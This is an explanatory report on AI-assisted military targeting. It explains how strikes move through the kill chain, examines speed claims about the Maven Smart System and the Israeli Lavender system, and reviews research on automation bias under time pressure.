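# Time pressure in AI-assisted strike decisions and the danger to civilians

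## How a strike is decided and where the time goes

Armed forces use the term kill chain for the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. For most of the past century, large staffs did this work by hand, reading photographs, intercepted messages and maps. Several militaries, including those of the United States, Israel and Ukraine, now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of it. The software company Palantir makes the main American platform, the Maven Smart System. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the scale of the campaign drew attention to such systems. In *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026) cite reports of nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours and say this scale depended on decades of collected data.

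People still approve AI-assisted strikes, and the dispute is over how long they have to consider each one. Critics, including advisers to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), hold that faster targeting removes the time commanders use to confirm the target, look for alternatives or cancel the attack. Defenders answer that the software saves clerical labour and that some targets can be struck only for a short time. Both sides are arguing about deliberation time, the time in which people can question, check or change a proposed strike while someone can still stop it. How much deliberation time there is, and where in the process it falls, depends first on whether the strike was planned in advance.

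### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

Deliberate targeting covers strikes planned in advance, usually days to months ahead. Dynamic targeting covers targets that staffs find, or that change, too late for the normal planning cycle. *Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018), the US manual on targeting, sets the dividing line at roughly the current 24-hour period of operations. Some targets, such as "on-call" targets, involve both kinds of targeting. Planners prepare the attack without knowing when the on-call target will appear, so the preparation is deliberate and the execution is usually dynamic.

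A deliberate strike goes through a long cycle. The commander sets objectives, analysts study possible targets, and specialists match weapons to the targets and estimate the effects. The commander then approves a ranked list of targets, which units use to plan their missions. Todd Huntley, a former US Navy lawyer who advised special operations forces on airstrikes, writes in *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process* (2022) that a board of operations officers, planners, intelligence analysts, logisticians, weather specialists and lawyers usually does this work, and that vetting takes weeks or months.

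Dynamic strikes go through a "strike cell", a room staffed around the clock by much the same mix of experts, and take hours or sometimes minutes. Huntley notes that the vast majority of US targeting in the two decades before 2022 was dynamic. The Joint Chiefs apply the same general standards to dynamic and deliberate strikes, but accept that staffs may know a dynamic target in less detail. Such a target counts as ready once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements.

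Self-defence strikes are dynamic strikes with fewer checks, though the law of war still applies in full. Troops under fire can often call one in without a formal collateral damage estimate, the forecast of harm to civilians and civilian buildings that staffs otherwise make before a strike. A specially trained soldier on the ground may make a rougher estimate. The highest-ranking person present may also hold authority that normally belongs to a general.

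### One strike, step by step

The Joint Chiefs divide the execution of a strike into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose a radar detects rockets leaving the edge of a town, and the lorry carrying the launcher drives off before anyone can respond. The lorry was not on the day's target list, so the strike cell handles it.

Intelligence staff search the area for a target with whatever sensors they can get. Anything they detect is at first only an "emerging target", which they have to sort. It may need action now, or planners may be able to deal with it another day. If it is not a target, staff discard it or enter it on the no-strike list, the register of protected places, such as schools and hospitals, that forces must not attack. If they cannot tell, they keep looking. Sifting takes up most of the time at this stage. Tollast and colleagues point out that ground radar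 can pick up scores of vehicles and people at once, potentially hundreds, and that somebody or something still has to identify them visually.

A drone now sees a lorry parked beside a row of workshops. Fixing the target means confirming that the lorry is the launcher, which the military calls positive identification, and locating it accurately enough for a weapon. Analysts also estimate how long the lorry will stay exposed, which determines how quickly everyone after them must work. Delays at this stage often come from equipment. Radio direction-finding loses accuracy at long range and an enemy can transmit false signals, so, as Tollast and colleagues explain, a targeting cell will want aerial or satellite images unless the place is remote and unpopulated. The cell may have to wait for those images because other units want the same sensors.

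How long tracking lasts depends on the target. The drone crew keep the lorry in view, and if they lose it, the cell has to fix its location again, or perhaps find it again. The crew can also watch who else is there. Over hours or days, this builds up a pattern of life, a picture of who comes and goes at a place and when. If the lorry may leave in ten minutes, the crew will have time to learn very little of this pattern.

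The fourth step, which the Joint Chiefs call "target", contains most of the checks. They say it can be "time-consuming due to the large number of requirements to satisfy". Operations staff confirm that the lorry fits the commander's criteria, the law of war and the rules of engagement, and that no list forbids or restricts an attack on it. Targeting specialists choose a weapon and an aiming point. Others make sure that no friendly troops or aircraft are in the way. Several of these jobs can be done at the same time, but each takes time for different reasons.

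Checking a location against the no-strike list can be very quick. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* (2025) describes a Palantir tool that searches a set radius around a proposed target, always against the global no-strike list and also against any other data the user selects. The article also notes that the list can be out of date. Finding out whether a workshop has since become a clinic requires recent images or a phone call, and someone has to think to check.

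The collateral damage estimate combines computer modelling of the weapon's effects with what is known about the surrounding buildings and the people in them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) qualify specialist analysts for this task in a five-day course. In planned strikes, staff make a separate estimate for each type of weapon under consideration, so every alternative a commander asks for takes more time. Huntley adds that the method does not account for civilians who pass through unexpectedly or for secondary explosions. This matters for the lorry, partly because a rocket launcher may well carry ammunition.

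A military lawyer advises but has no veto. Huntley writes that the job often consisted of asking an analyst how recent the information was and what connected the person or object to the enemy, and that making the analyst answer aloud exposed gaps. He also insists that a lawyer who arrives moments before a strike cannot do this properly, because the lawyer needs to have followed the operation, attended the planning and learned how the estimates work. A lawyer who gives a thirty-second answer has therefore already spent much of the time it required.

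The strike then needs approval. Who gives it depends on the target and the expected harm, and the most sensitive US cases go up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Joint Chiefs do not allow a casualty figure alone to determine whether a strike is approved or referred upward. Each level of referral adds briefing and waiting. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that early in the Afghan war the four-star head of Central Command had to approve every bomb, and that in 2015 planners could need more than 45 days to get a target in Syria approved. He blamed a demand for complete certainty that some strikes would harm no civilians. By his account, faster paperwork would have shortened the wait only if it also provided that certainty.

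In the engage step, the order goes to a crew, who must receive and understand it. Identification continues, because a bus may pull up beside the target. Somebody can call off the strike until the weapon is released, or for a short while afterwards with some guided weapons, and deliberation time ends at that point. The assess step starts with a first look at the damage and may lead to another attack if a miss is confirmed. A fuller assessment of the damage, including harm to civilians, comes later.

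These steps can merge. An aircraft that carries both camera and missile may find, identify and hit a target with a much shorter approval. For a deliberate target, the steps on the day mostly confirm decisions that people made long before. Two minutes of review before release may be ample for a barracks that analysts have studied for months, provided the study is still correct, but very little for the lorry. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), a detailed manual from a US inter-service doctrine centre, gives fuller procedures, but its distribution is restricted.

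### Where the software sits

A decision-support system is software that gathers and analyses data and may recommend targets or attacks, while a person approves the strike. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) argue in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that diplomats and scholars have concentrated on autonomous weapons and given too little attention to decision support, which may have more influence on how force is used.

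Older decision-support programs, such as one that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, always return the same answer to the same input. Newer systems learn patterns from large amounts of data, and their users often cannot follow how an input led to an output. Militaries can use these newer systems at any step of the kill chain, for example to flag a lorry in a video feed, match it to earlier sightings, propose a weapon or estimate the damage. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn against taking the word "support" at face value, because a system can also weaken the judgement of the person it is supposed to help.

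The boundary between the two categories depends more on the approval step than on the code. Tollast and colleagues describe a drone that inspects something a satellite has detected and instantly sends the coordinates to an artillery unit. This is decision support if an officer has to approve the strike, but if the guns fire as soon as the coordinates arrive, no person takes part in the kill chain. An officer who has a few seconds and no means of checking falls somewhere between these cases, so it matters how long the approval takes as well as whether there is one.

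### Three clocks

Public arguments about speed in targeting run together three different quantities.

The time from detection to impact starts when a sensor first registers the target and ends when the weapon lands. It was falling long before the current generation of AI. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The AI-enhanced kill chain* (2022) cites the US officer Mike Benitez, who recalled that in the early 1990s it seemed "crazy" to think aircraft could hit an emerging target in under ten minutes. In the 1991 Gulf war, Iraqi missile launchers could be miles away by the time US radar had located their firing point. Armed drones, which the CIA used to kill an al-Qaeda leader in Yemen in 2002, shortened this delay by putting the camera and the missile on the same aircraft.

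Staff hours are the total time people spend working on a target, whether that work takes a morning or several years. They can be enormous even when the strike is quick. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* refers to thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists ahead of possible wars. Staff hours also limit how many targets a force can handle. Hart (2025) writes in *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* that NATO struggled to deal with 20 to 30 targets a day over Libya in 2011, partly because it was short of aircraft, but also because trained targeting staff were scarce and their systems could not move data fast enough.

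The approver's time runs from when a proposal reaches the person with authority until that person has to answer. People who worry about rubber-stamping usually have this period in mind, and it has the least public documentation. Time pressure can also affect earlier steps. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which the civilian-casualty monitor Airwars built with the AI Now Institute, describes a fictional strike in which an analyst gets three minutes to review why an algorithm has rated a man as an enemy fighter. The analyst skips some of the evidence and confirms the rating, and the command signs off quickly. The story shows how a deadline could weaken a check before the approver sees the case, but it isn't evidence of how long real analysts get.

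Accounts of how AI speeds up strikes can easily mix different quantities. Jones and Kinsella (2026), in *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'*, begin with the Second World War, when going from aerial photographs to a finished target file could take weeks or months. They then discuss the interval between identifying a target and striking it, and cite an American corps that used AI to cut an intelligence team from 2,000 people to 20. The Second World War figure covers preparation, while the corps figure is a headcount and doesn't show whether any commander had less time to think. They also quote a former Israeli intelligence agent who gave a figure of "sixty seconds" for the strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader. That minute could be counted from the final order, or from the first explosion to the last, so it doesn't show how long anyone had prepared or deliberated.

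The three quantities can also move in different directions. If software halves the staff hours behind each target, a headquarters can use the saved time to study the same targets more carefully or to send twice as many to the approver. If it sends twice as many, the approver has less time for each, even though nobody meant to shorten any check.

By rough arithmetic, a single approving post working around the clock would have had between 48 and 72 minutes for each target at the Libyan rate. Hart, a retired British air vice-marshal who now advises the technology company Oracle, wants to raise capacity more than tenfold without adding targeting staff. At 300 targets a day, the same post would have under five minutes for each. Tollast and colleagues mention a European general who would like to identify 3,000 targets a day, which would leave 29 seconds for each. Identifying a target is not the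 same as striking it, and no army would send all 3,000 to one post. With a hundred posts, there would again be 48 minutes for each target. The approver's time therefore depends heavily on how many people may approve, and Tollast and colleagues expect that in a large war most of these decisions would have to pass to mid-level or even junior commanders.

### The argument for taking longer

In October 2023 Ruben Stewart and Georgia Hinds, a military adviser and a legal adviser at the ICRC, argued on the organisation's blog that extra time helps a commander in three ways. The commander can see more, because some facts about a place, above all its pattern of life, emerge only over time. The commander can understand more, because people grasp a confused situation by working through it, and an officer who receives a finished plan from a machine has not done that work. The commander can also develop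 more options, such as moving other units into position, warning residents or deciding not to use force. Civilians can use the extra time to take shelter or leave.

Stewart and Hinds accept that AI could help people gather and analyse information about civilians faster and more widely, and that this could lead to better decisions. But they dispute the argument that AI will leave more time for tactical patience by speeding up the tedious steps. Tactical patience means deliberately holding fire to learn more or gain options when there is no need to shoot at once. They say this argument oversimplifies targeting, because time is useful throughout the process, not only at the final decision to fire.

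The reply is convincing for steps where staff learn something by doing the work, such as comparing two sources that disagree or drawing up a second plan. It is less convincing for steps like retyping coordinates from one system into another, which teaches staff nothing about the target. Saving minutes there is a gain if the headquarters uses them to study the target. The post draws mainly on military planning guidance, research on automation and a few incidents, and does not compare fast decisions with slow ones.

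For their reasoning to show that AI-driven speed endangers civilians, three further things have to be true. First, AI must be cutting back the checks themselves, not only speeding up clerical work. Officials certainly feel pressure in that direction. The team behind Britain's Digital Targeting Web, a programme to link sensors, commanders and weapons, adopted the principle that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues call this a fundamental misunderstanding, since safeguards are additional steps and so take time. They are right that adding a safeguard takes time, but a machine can also carry out an existing one faster without weakening it, as with the radius search against the no-strike list. There is little detailed public data on whether checks in recent AI-assisted campaigns were sufficient, so it is hard to establish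 what happens in practice.

For time pressure to endanger civilians, the lost time must also be time that staffs would have used to protect them. A drone watching the workshops for another hour might show that families live above them. Staffs learn nothing about the target while the file waits for a signature, though the residents might happen to leave in the meantime. The 45 days that planners reported in 2015 could have been mostly such checks or mostly waiting, and the length of the delay is not enough to tell which.

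Finally, less time must lead to more wrongful or avoidable harm, meaning harm that a longer look would have prevented, and not just more harm from more strikes. The reviews of US airstrikes that Huntley summarises found that mistakes that killed civilians were more likely in dynamic and self-defence strikes than in deliberate ones, as Stewart and Hinds would predict. But the strikes differed in more than timing. Deliberate targets were often plain military objects such as bases and tanks, while dynamic targets were more often ambiguous, and the cell had to use whatever intelligence and weapons were at hand. Isolating the effect of time would require comparing decisions about similar targets, made with similar information, by people who had different amounts of time to decide.

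## How AI shortens the steps and leaves seconds for each target

How much AI cuts the time people have for each target depends on which tasks the software takes over and how many targets they then have to handle. Most public claims about speed concern two systems, the American Maven Smart System and the Israeli program Lavender. The Maven figures come from army exercises and the 2026 war with Iran, and are mostly counts of targets or staff. The Lavender figure, about 20 seconds a target, is one officer's account of how long a single check took in Gaza.

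### From sensor feed to strike order

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir stepped in soon afterwards. Maven still refers to the wider programme, which includes separate software for recognising targets in images. The Maven Smart System is the platform where staff see the results and act on them. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, draws on official demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents. It puts the number of users at roughly 80,000.

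The platform first combines the data. CSIS cites reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into the platform in 2024. Analysts used to view drone video, radar and intercepted signals on separate systems, and sometimes worked from printouts. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staff had used eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand. They now see the data on one map.

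Computer-vision software then searches the images and draws a yellow box around each possible target. There are too many images for people to search by eye. A satellite company's technology chief told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of the company's images. Analysts still review the labels, and CSIS says the platform makes this review "quick and straightforward". In the example of the rocket launcher near the workshops, the software could pick out a lorry in the drone feed, but an analyst would have to confirm that it was the launcher.

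Analysts' confirmation is useful only if they are willing to doubt the software's detections. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the platform. Soldiers there noticed that detection got worse as the weather changed, and operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall.

A detection becomes a candidate for attack when a user selects it. Staff then narrow the candidates to lawful targets and rank them by priority. Language models, AI systems that work with text, can answer questions about reports, find patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Maven used Anthropic's model Claude when the Iran war began, but the Pentagon has since told its suppliers to remove Claude after a dispute over the terms of use.

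The Pentagon has also built a "civilian environment layer" for Maven. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey cite the Pentagon's report that this layer and an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilian surroundings by 97 per cent in an army exercise. They object that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy. Still, the example shows that software can speed up checks meant to protect civilians as well as the search for targets.

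To match the target with a weapon, an algorithm then ranks the aircraft and other units that could carry out the strike. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, and picks one. The request then goes up the chain of command in the same software. According to Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, an officer either authorises the strike or forwards the file for further approval. An American general told C4ISRNET in 2024 that staff could pass on a target in under a minute. After the strike, users watch the effects through the same feeds and store the damage assessment.

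The software does most of the data fusion, object detection and weapon ranking. People confirm detections, choose the target and the weapon, judge whether the attack is lawful and give the order. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" because people validate what the software labels. This holds only if they have time to check the evidence behind each label, and CSIS gives no typical time for either validation or approval. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, says that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He warns that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors.

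### Where the headline figures come from

Writers on Maven often repeat that 20 soldiers now do the work of 2,000 and that the army wants 1,000 decisions an hour. Both figures come from Probasco's study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The study is based on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and a visit to one exercise.

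The staff comparison comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that start with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. Probasco writes that the corps matched the performance of a US targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient in American military history. The corps's cell had roughly 20 people, while the earlier one had the support of more than 2,000 staff. Probasco omits operational details as unfit for publication, so readers cannot tell what "performance" covered or how many targets either cell handled.

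Later accounts of this comparison are less precise. CSET writes in a 2026 follow-up that 20 people accomplished what "had required a team of 2,000", and Jones and Kinsella describe a team that AI reduced from 2,000 to 20. Probasco compared a wartime operation with an exercise held about two decades later, so no single team shrank.

Army leaders hoped firing units would make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, which Probasco explains as "choosing and dismissing targets", so decisions not to strike count too. In August 2024, Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* described the "ultimate goal" as 1,000 "tactical decisions" an hour. By 2026, Vision of Humanity had restated the figure as "one every 3.6 seconds" and written that Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, had "seemingly confirmed" that the benchmark had been reached.

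In a video released on 11 March 2026, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, Cooper said that AI could now finish within seconds "processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days". Cooper added that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, but did not name any system or identify the processes in the statement.

Some of them may involve no judgement about targets. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, cites a general who said AI had cut the time needed to get intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Faster warnings of this sort do not reduce the review of a strike, but letting a machine identify a target in seconds, with nobody checking its answer, would reduce it greatly. Cooper's sentence could describe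 either case.

The pace of the Iran campaign is better documented. O'Connor reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours. *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* (Schogol, 2026) describes a sworn declaration in which Stanley stated that the military had used AI to deliver over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Cooper gave a total of more than 5,500 by 11 March. O'Connor puts the figure at 13,000 after one month, while Brennan gives more than 13,000 in 38 days. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 US strikes. O'Connor adds that by July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted.

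The first day averaged about 42 targets an hour and the 38 days about 14, both far below the army's goal. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. Even 5,000 a day is only about 208 an hour, and processing a target does not mean striking it.

Maven's contribution to the pace is uncertain. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. But Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Cooper described the campaign as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. If scale means the number of targets, American forces managed about half as many in 2003 without Maven, though with far more staff.

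These totals also do not show how long anyone spent reviewing each target, since staff may have studied many of them well before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the windows for reviewing intelligence were "exceedingly small", but gave no figure.

### Dividing the staff's time among the targets

A simple formula gives the average time available:

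review time per target = reviewers × working time ÷ targets

Review time is measured here in person-time, so ten minutes from each of three people makes 30 person-minutes. At 1,000 decisions an hour, 20 reviewers have 72 person-seconds for each decision and 2,000 reviewers have two person-hours. In both cases the staff as a whole completes one decision every 3.6 seconds, but each review can take longer because reviewers work on different targets at the same time. A reviewer would have only 3.6 seconds per target if one person had to examine every target.

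The table applies the formula to the army's goal and to the two Iranian averages. The staff sizes are illustrative because the number of people who reviewed targets for Iran is not public. Each staff size is the number of reviewers on duty at any given time, around the clock.

| Pace | 1 reviewer on duty | 20 on duty | 2,000 on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 decisions in an hour | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds | 2 hours |
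| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 86 seconds | 29 minutes | 48 hours |
| 13,000 targets in 38 days | 4 minutes | 84 minutes | 140 hours |

The Iranian rows include only targets that US forces struck, although reviewers must also have spent time on targets they rejected. An average also doesn't show how a staff divides its work. If three people have to see every file in the first row, each of the 20 reviewers can spend only 24 seconds on a file. If they can instead dismiss 900 of the 1,000 candidates after ten seconds apiece, they have ten and a half minutes for each of the remaining 100. A single commander who has to sign everything will still be short of time, no matter how many analysts there are.

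A large number of targets can shorten the review of each, even when none is urgent. Suppose 20 reviewers have ten hours to examine 400 bridges and depots, or half an hour for each. If headquarters asks for 4,000 by the same evening, they have three minutes. That pressure comes from the number requested, since the bridges and depots will still be there next week. A commander may want to hit many places at once for surprise, but staff can prepare such a list beforehand. Adding reviewers would also allow more time for each target, but it would not extend the deadline when a launcher is about to drive away.

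Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel who defends Project Maven and was its founding director, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and about 3 per cent analysing it. Joseph Votel, a former head of Central Command, told Schogol that his command often left a lot of information unexamined because it had too few analysts. If software did all the collecting and nothing else changed, analysts could study each target for more than 30 times as long. If each analyst then had ten times as many targets, they could still spend about three times as long on each as before.

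The comparison of 20 staff with 2,000 supports the opposite conclusion. If both cells handled the same number of targets in the same time, the newer one had one-hundredth of the older one's person-time for each target. By Cukor's ratio, analysis alone had taken three-hundredths of the older cell's time. So even if the 20 people collected no data, they would have had two-thirds less time to analyze each target. This is only a rough check, because Cukor was speaking loosely and many of the 2,000 may have had other jobs. Still, it suggests that cutting staff can use up the time that software saves, just as adding targets can.

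### The twenty-second check in Gaza

In Gaza, the demand for more targets came from the top of the government. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinion essay in +972 Magazine, Ben Daniel (2026) retells an exchange published by the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. About two days into the war, Herzi Halevi, then head of the armed forces, told the cabinet that aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November 2023, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day, compared with about 340 a day in the later American campaign in Iran.

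*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation published by +972 Magazine with the Hebrew site Local Call, gives the fullest account of how the army found so many targets. Its sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. They described Lavender as a system that rates people, while another system, the Gospel, marks buildings.

Lavender draws on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. According to the officers, it gives almost every one of them a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its developers trained it on data about known members, and it searches for others with similar traits. A book by the commander of intelligence Unit 8200 lists traits that such a machine could use, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing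 phones every few months.

Before the war, the army permitted strikes at home only on senior commanders, and officers assembled evidence on each one. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people in Israel, the army extended this permission to every member of Hamas's armed wing. Officers could not assemble evidence in the same way for tens of thousands of people. About two weeks into the war, the sources said, staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found 90 per cent of them correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence or the reasons for a score. At its peak, Lavender marked some 37,000 people.

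For junior suspects, only one identity check remained. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he just made sure the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women, and that a voice was enough to tell. He spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled "dozens of them every day" and felt he had "zero added value as a human". If the target was male, B. had permission to bomb him "subject to an examination of collateral damage".

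The 20 seconds were therefore for checking who the person was, and other steps followed. Tracking programs, one of them named "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a suspect entered his family's house, which the air force usually bombed at night. The sources said the check for collateral damage was also brief. For much of the early period, the army set a fixed limit of 15 or 20 civilians who could die with each junior suspect, and it used software to estimate how many people were in the house. The fixed limit saved time because nobody had to weigh each case individually.

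Some retellings present the 20 seconds that B. usually spent on a target as a deadline. Shoker and Dorsey write that some soldiers reportedly had "only 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000". In Abraham's report, four sources give the figure of 37,000, but the 20 seconds come only from B.'s account of his own practice.

At 20 seconds each, checking all 37,000 names would have taken about 206 hours of work, which twenty officers could have finished in a little over ten hours. At half an hour each, it would have taken 18,500 hours, or about 19 days for 100 analysts working ten hours a day. That is slow for an army at war, though less so if the analysts checked only people the air force was about to attack. It is not known how many of the 37,000 people were checked or bombed.

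If B.'s "dozens" of targets means 50 a day, the checks took up about 17 minutes of his day, and an eight-hour shift would have allowed nearly ten minutes for each target. He presumably had other duties, but he may have had time for a longer look. The protocol required nothing more, and B. said the army had dropped independent review to save time and produce targets in bulk. Another source defended this as a sensible use of staff, saying of a junior militant that "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it".

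B. recalled his superiors shouting, "Bring us more targets." On days when too few people scored high enough, the officers attacked at a lower threshold. A second source said he had once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, but the true number could be quite different. With a sample of 300, chance alone gives a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. The sample was also checked for affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than fighting for it. The list peaked at 37,000, so the threshold for marking someone was probably low at that point. B. said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

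The 20-second check, which only confirmed that the target was male, could catch hardly any of these errors. It would stop a strike if a suspect's wife was now using his phone, but not if he had given the phone to a son or brother, which B. said was how most of Lavender's mistakes arose. A few minutes spent reviewing the underlying intelligence might have exposed some of them.

The sources disagree about how long the practice lasted. An officer called E. said the army bombed junior militants in large numbers for only a week or two at the start of the war, and stopped mainly to save bombs. But the army reportedly approved adopting Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Another source said that a few weeks after that, around the time ground troops entered Gaza, officers extended the tracking to everyone Lavender had marked. If E.'s dates are right, much of the bombing of junior suspects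 came before the army relaxed the check. By April 2024, the sources said, the army had stopped producing such targets in bulk.

### The military's denial and the outside evidence

The Israeli military rejected the central claims. It told +972 that it does not use AI to designate people as militants, that no such kill list exists and that its systems are "auxiliary tools" for officers. Under its procedures, an analyst must independently verify that each target is lawful. Staff must also assess the expected military advantage and collateral damage separately for each attack. In a statement to The Guardian, quoted by GZERO Media, the military called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources".

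*Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal analysis published by Opinio Juris, finds the two accounts partly consistent. Both describe software that gathers scattered data about people, but they differ over whether an analyst properly examines the result before it goes to the team that handles the strike.

The public evidence about what the software does favours Abraham's sources. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. It ranks the results, and its users set the threshold for an attack. Such a system does more than cross-reference sources. The officer said Israel had first used it in the May 2021 fighting. He also insisted that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions", which is still the military's position. Israeli media reported the lecture at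 the time, and Abraham later obtained footage and slides.

Human Rights Watch (2024) examined Lavender, the Gospel and other Israeli tools, partly by using personal data on Gaza residents that the military had apparently posted online by mistake. That data can show what kind of information the army held, but not how long an officer spent on each name. The 20-second figure, the sample and the error rate come from anonymous testimony, and Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the claims.

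More testimony appeared in September 2026, when Abraham and Rachel Szor premiered *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Israeli army's acronym for collateral damage. The Guardian produced the film, which draws on 24 anonymous members of the Israeli military and intelligence services, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). That is more than the six officers in the 2024 report, but Abraham reported both accounts and neither names its witnesses, so the film is not an independent check on the earlier report.

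In *'NAZA'*, Abraham and Szor (2026) describe the killing of civilians as calculated and intentional. Ben Daniel argues that Israel's leaders already intended mass killing and that AI supplied the means. If they are right, longer reviews would have helped some people whom Lavender marked by mistake, but would have done little for families living with a correctly identified militant, because the army had already decided how many of them it was willing to kill.

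Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, replies that the film misrepresents a system designed to minimise casualties, and doubts that its witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. Applied to the 2024 report, that doubt is weaker against B.'s account of the 20-second check than against claims about what senior commanders authorised and why, because B. said he had carried out the check himself.

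## How people judge a machine's advice under time pressure

The officer in Gaza described checking each name for 20 seconds. A longer check would have made civilians safer only if he had used the time to question the machine's answer. Psychologists have studied how people use such time mainly by having volunteers match faces, screen luggage or solve puzzles with a computer's help. Haste makes people less accurate at these tasks when they work alone. Whether it also makes them accept more of a machine's mistakes is less certain, and seems to depend on whether they form their own view before they see the machine's answer.

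### Speed and accuracy

People usually make more mistakes when they decide faster, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. A deadline forces them to choose with less evidence.

Accuracy falls most steeply when time is very short. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reviews earlier experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same stranger. In one, people were right about 60 per cent of the time after seeing the photographs for a fifth of a second, little better than guessing. After two seconds they were right nearly 90 per cent of the time, and removing the time limit made little difference. In other experiments people did better with eight, ten or 30 seconds than with two. Without a deadline, most people answer in five or six seconds. Extra time therefore helps less and less once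 a person has taken in the useful detail in the photographs.

Haste can also change the kind of mistake people make. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports that accuracy fell from 90.4 per cent under low time pressure to 83.7 per cent under high pressure. Most of the loss came from missed objects, and false alarms rose less. An analyst scanning a video feed for civilians could also miss people. But if the analyst is searching for rocket launchers, a miss lets a launcher escape, so more misses do not always mean more danger to civilians.

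### Why haste should favour the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. It can lead people to act on a wrong output, such as a label that calls a farm lorry a rocket launcher. It can also lead them to do nothing because the machine gave no warning. For example, if the software marks nobody near a target, staff may not look for people there. Most of the experiments below test only the first kind of error, although overlooking civilians is often the second kind.

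A hurried person is likely to stop looking for contrary evidence early, because they can give an answer without it. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) review earlier research in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* and report that under time pressure, people's attention narrows and they use less of the available information. They also describe anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer or figure one sees. Moving away from it takes effort, and people stop sooner when they are short of time. If the first answer comes from the machine and is wrong, hurried people end up closer to the mistake.

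An accurate machine can make this worse, because people who rarely find a mistake have little reason to keep looking for one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

Anchoring can also lead people to reject a machine's advice, because someone who has already reached a view may keep it when time is short. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for the rejection of good automated advice.

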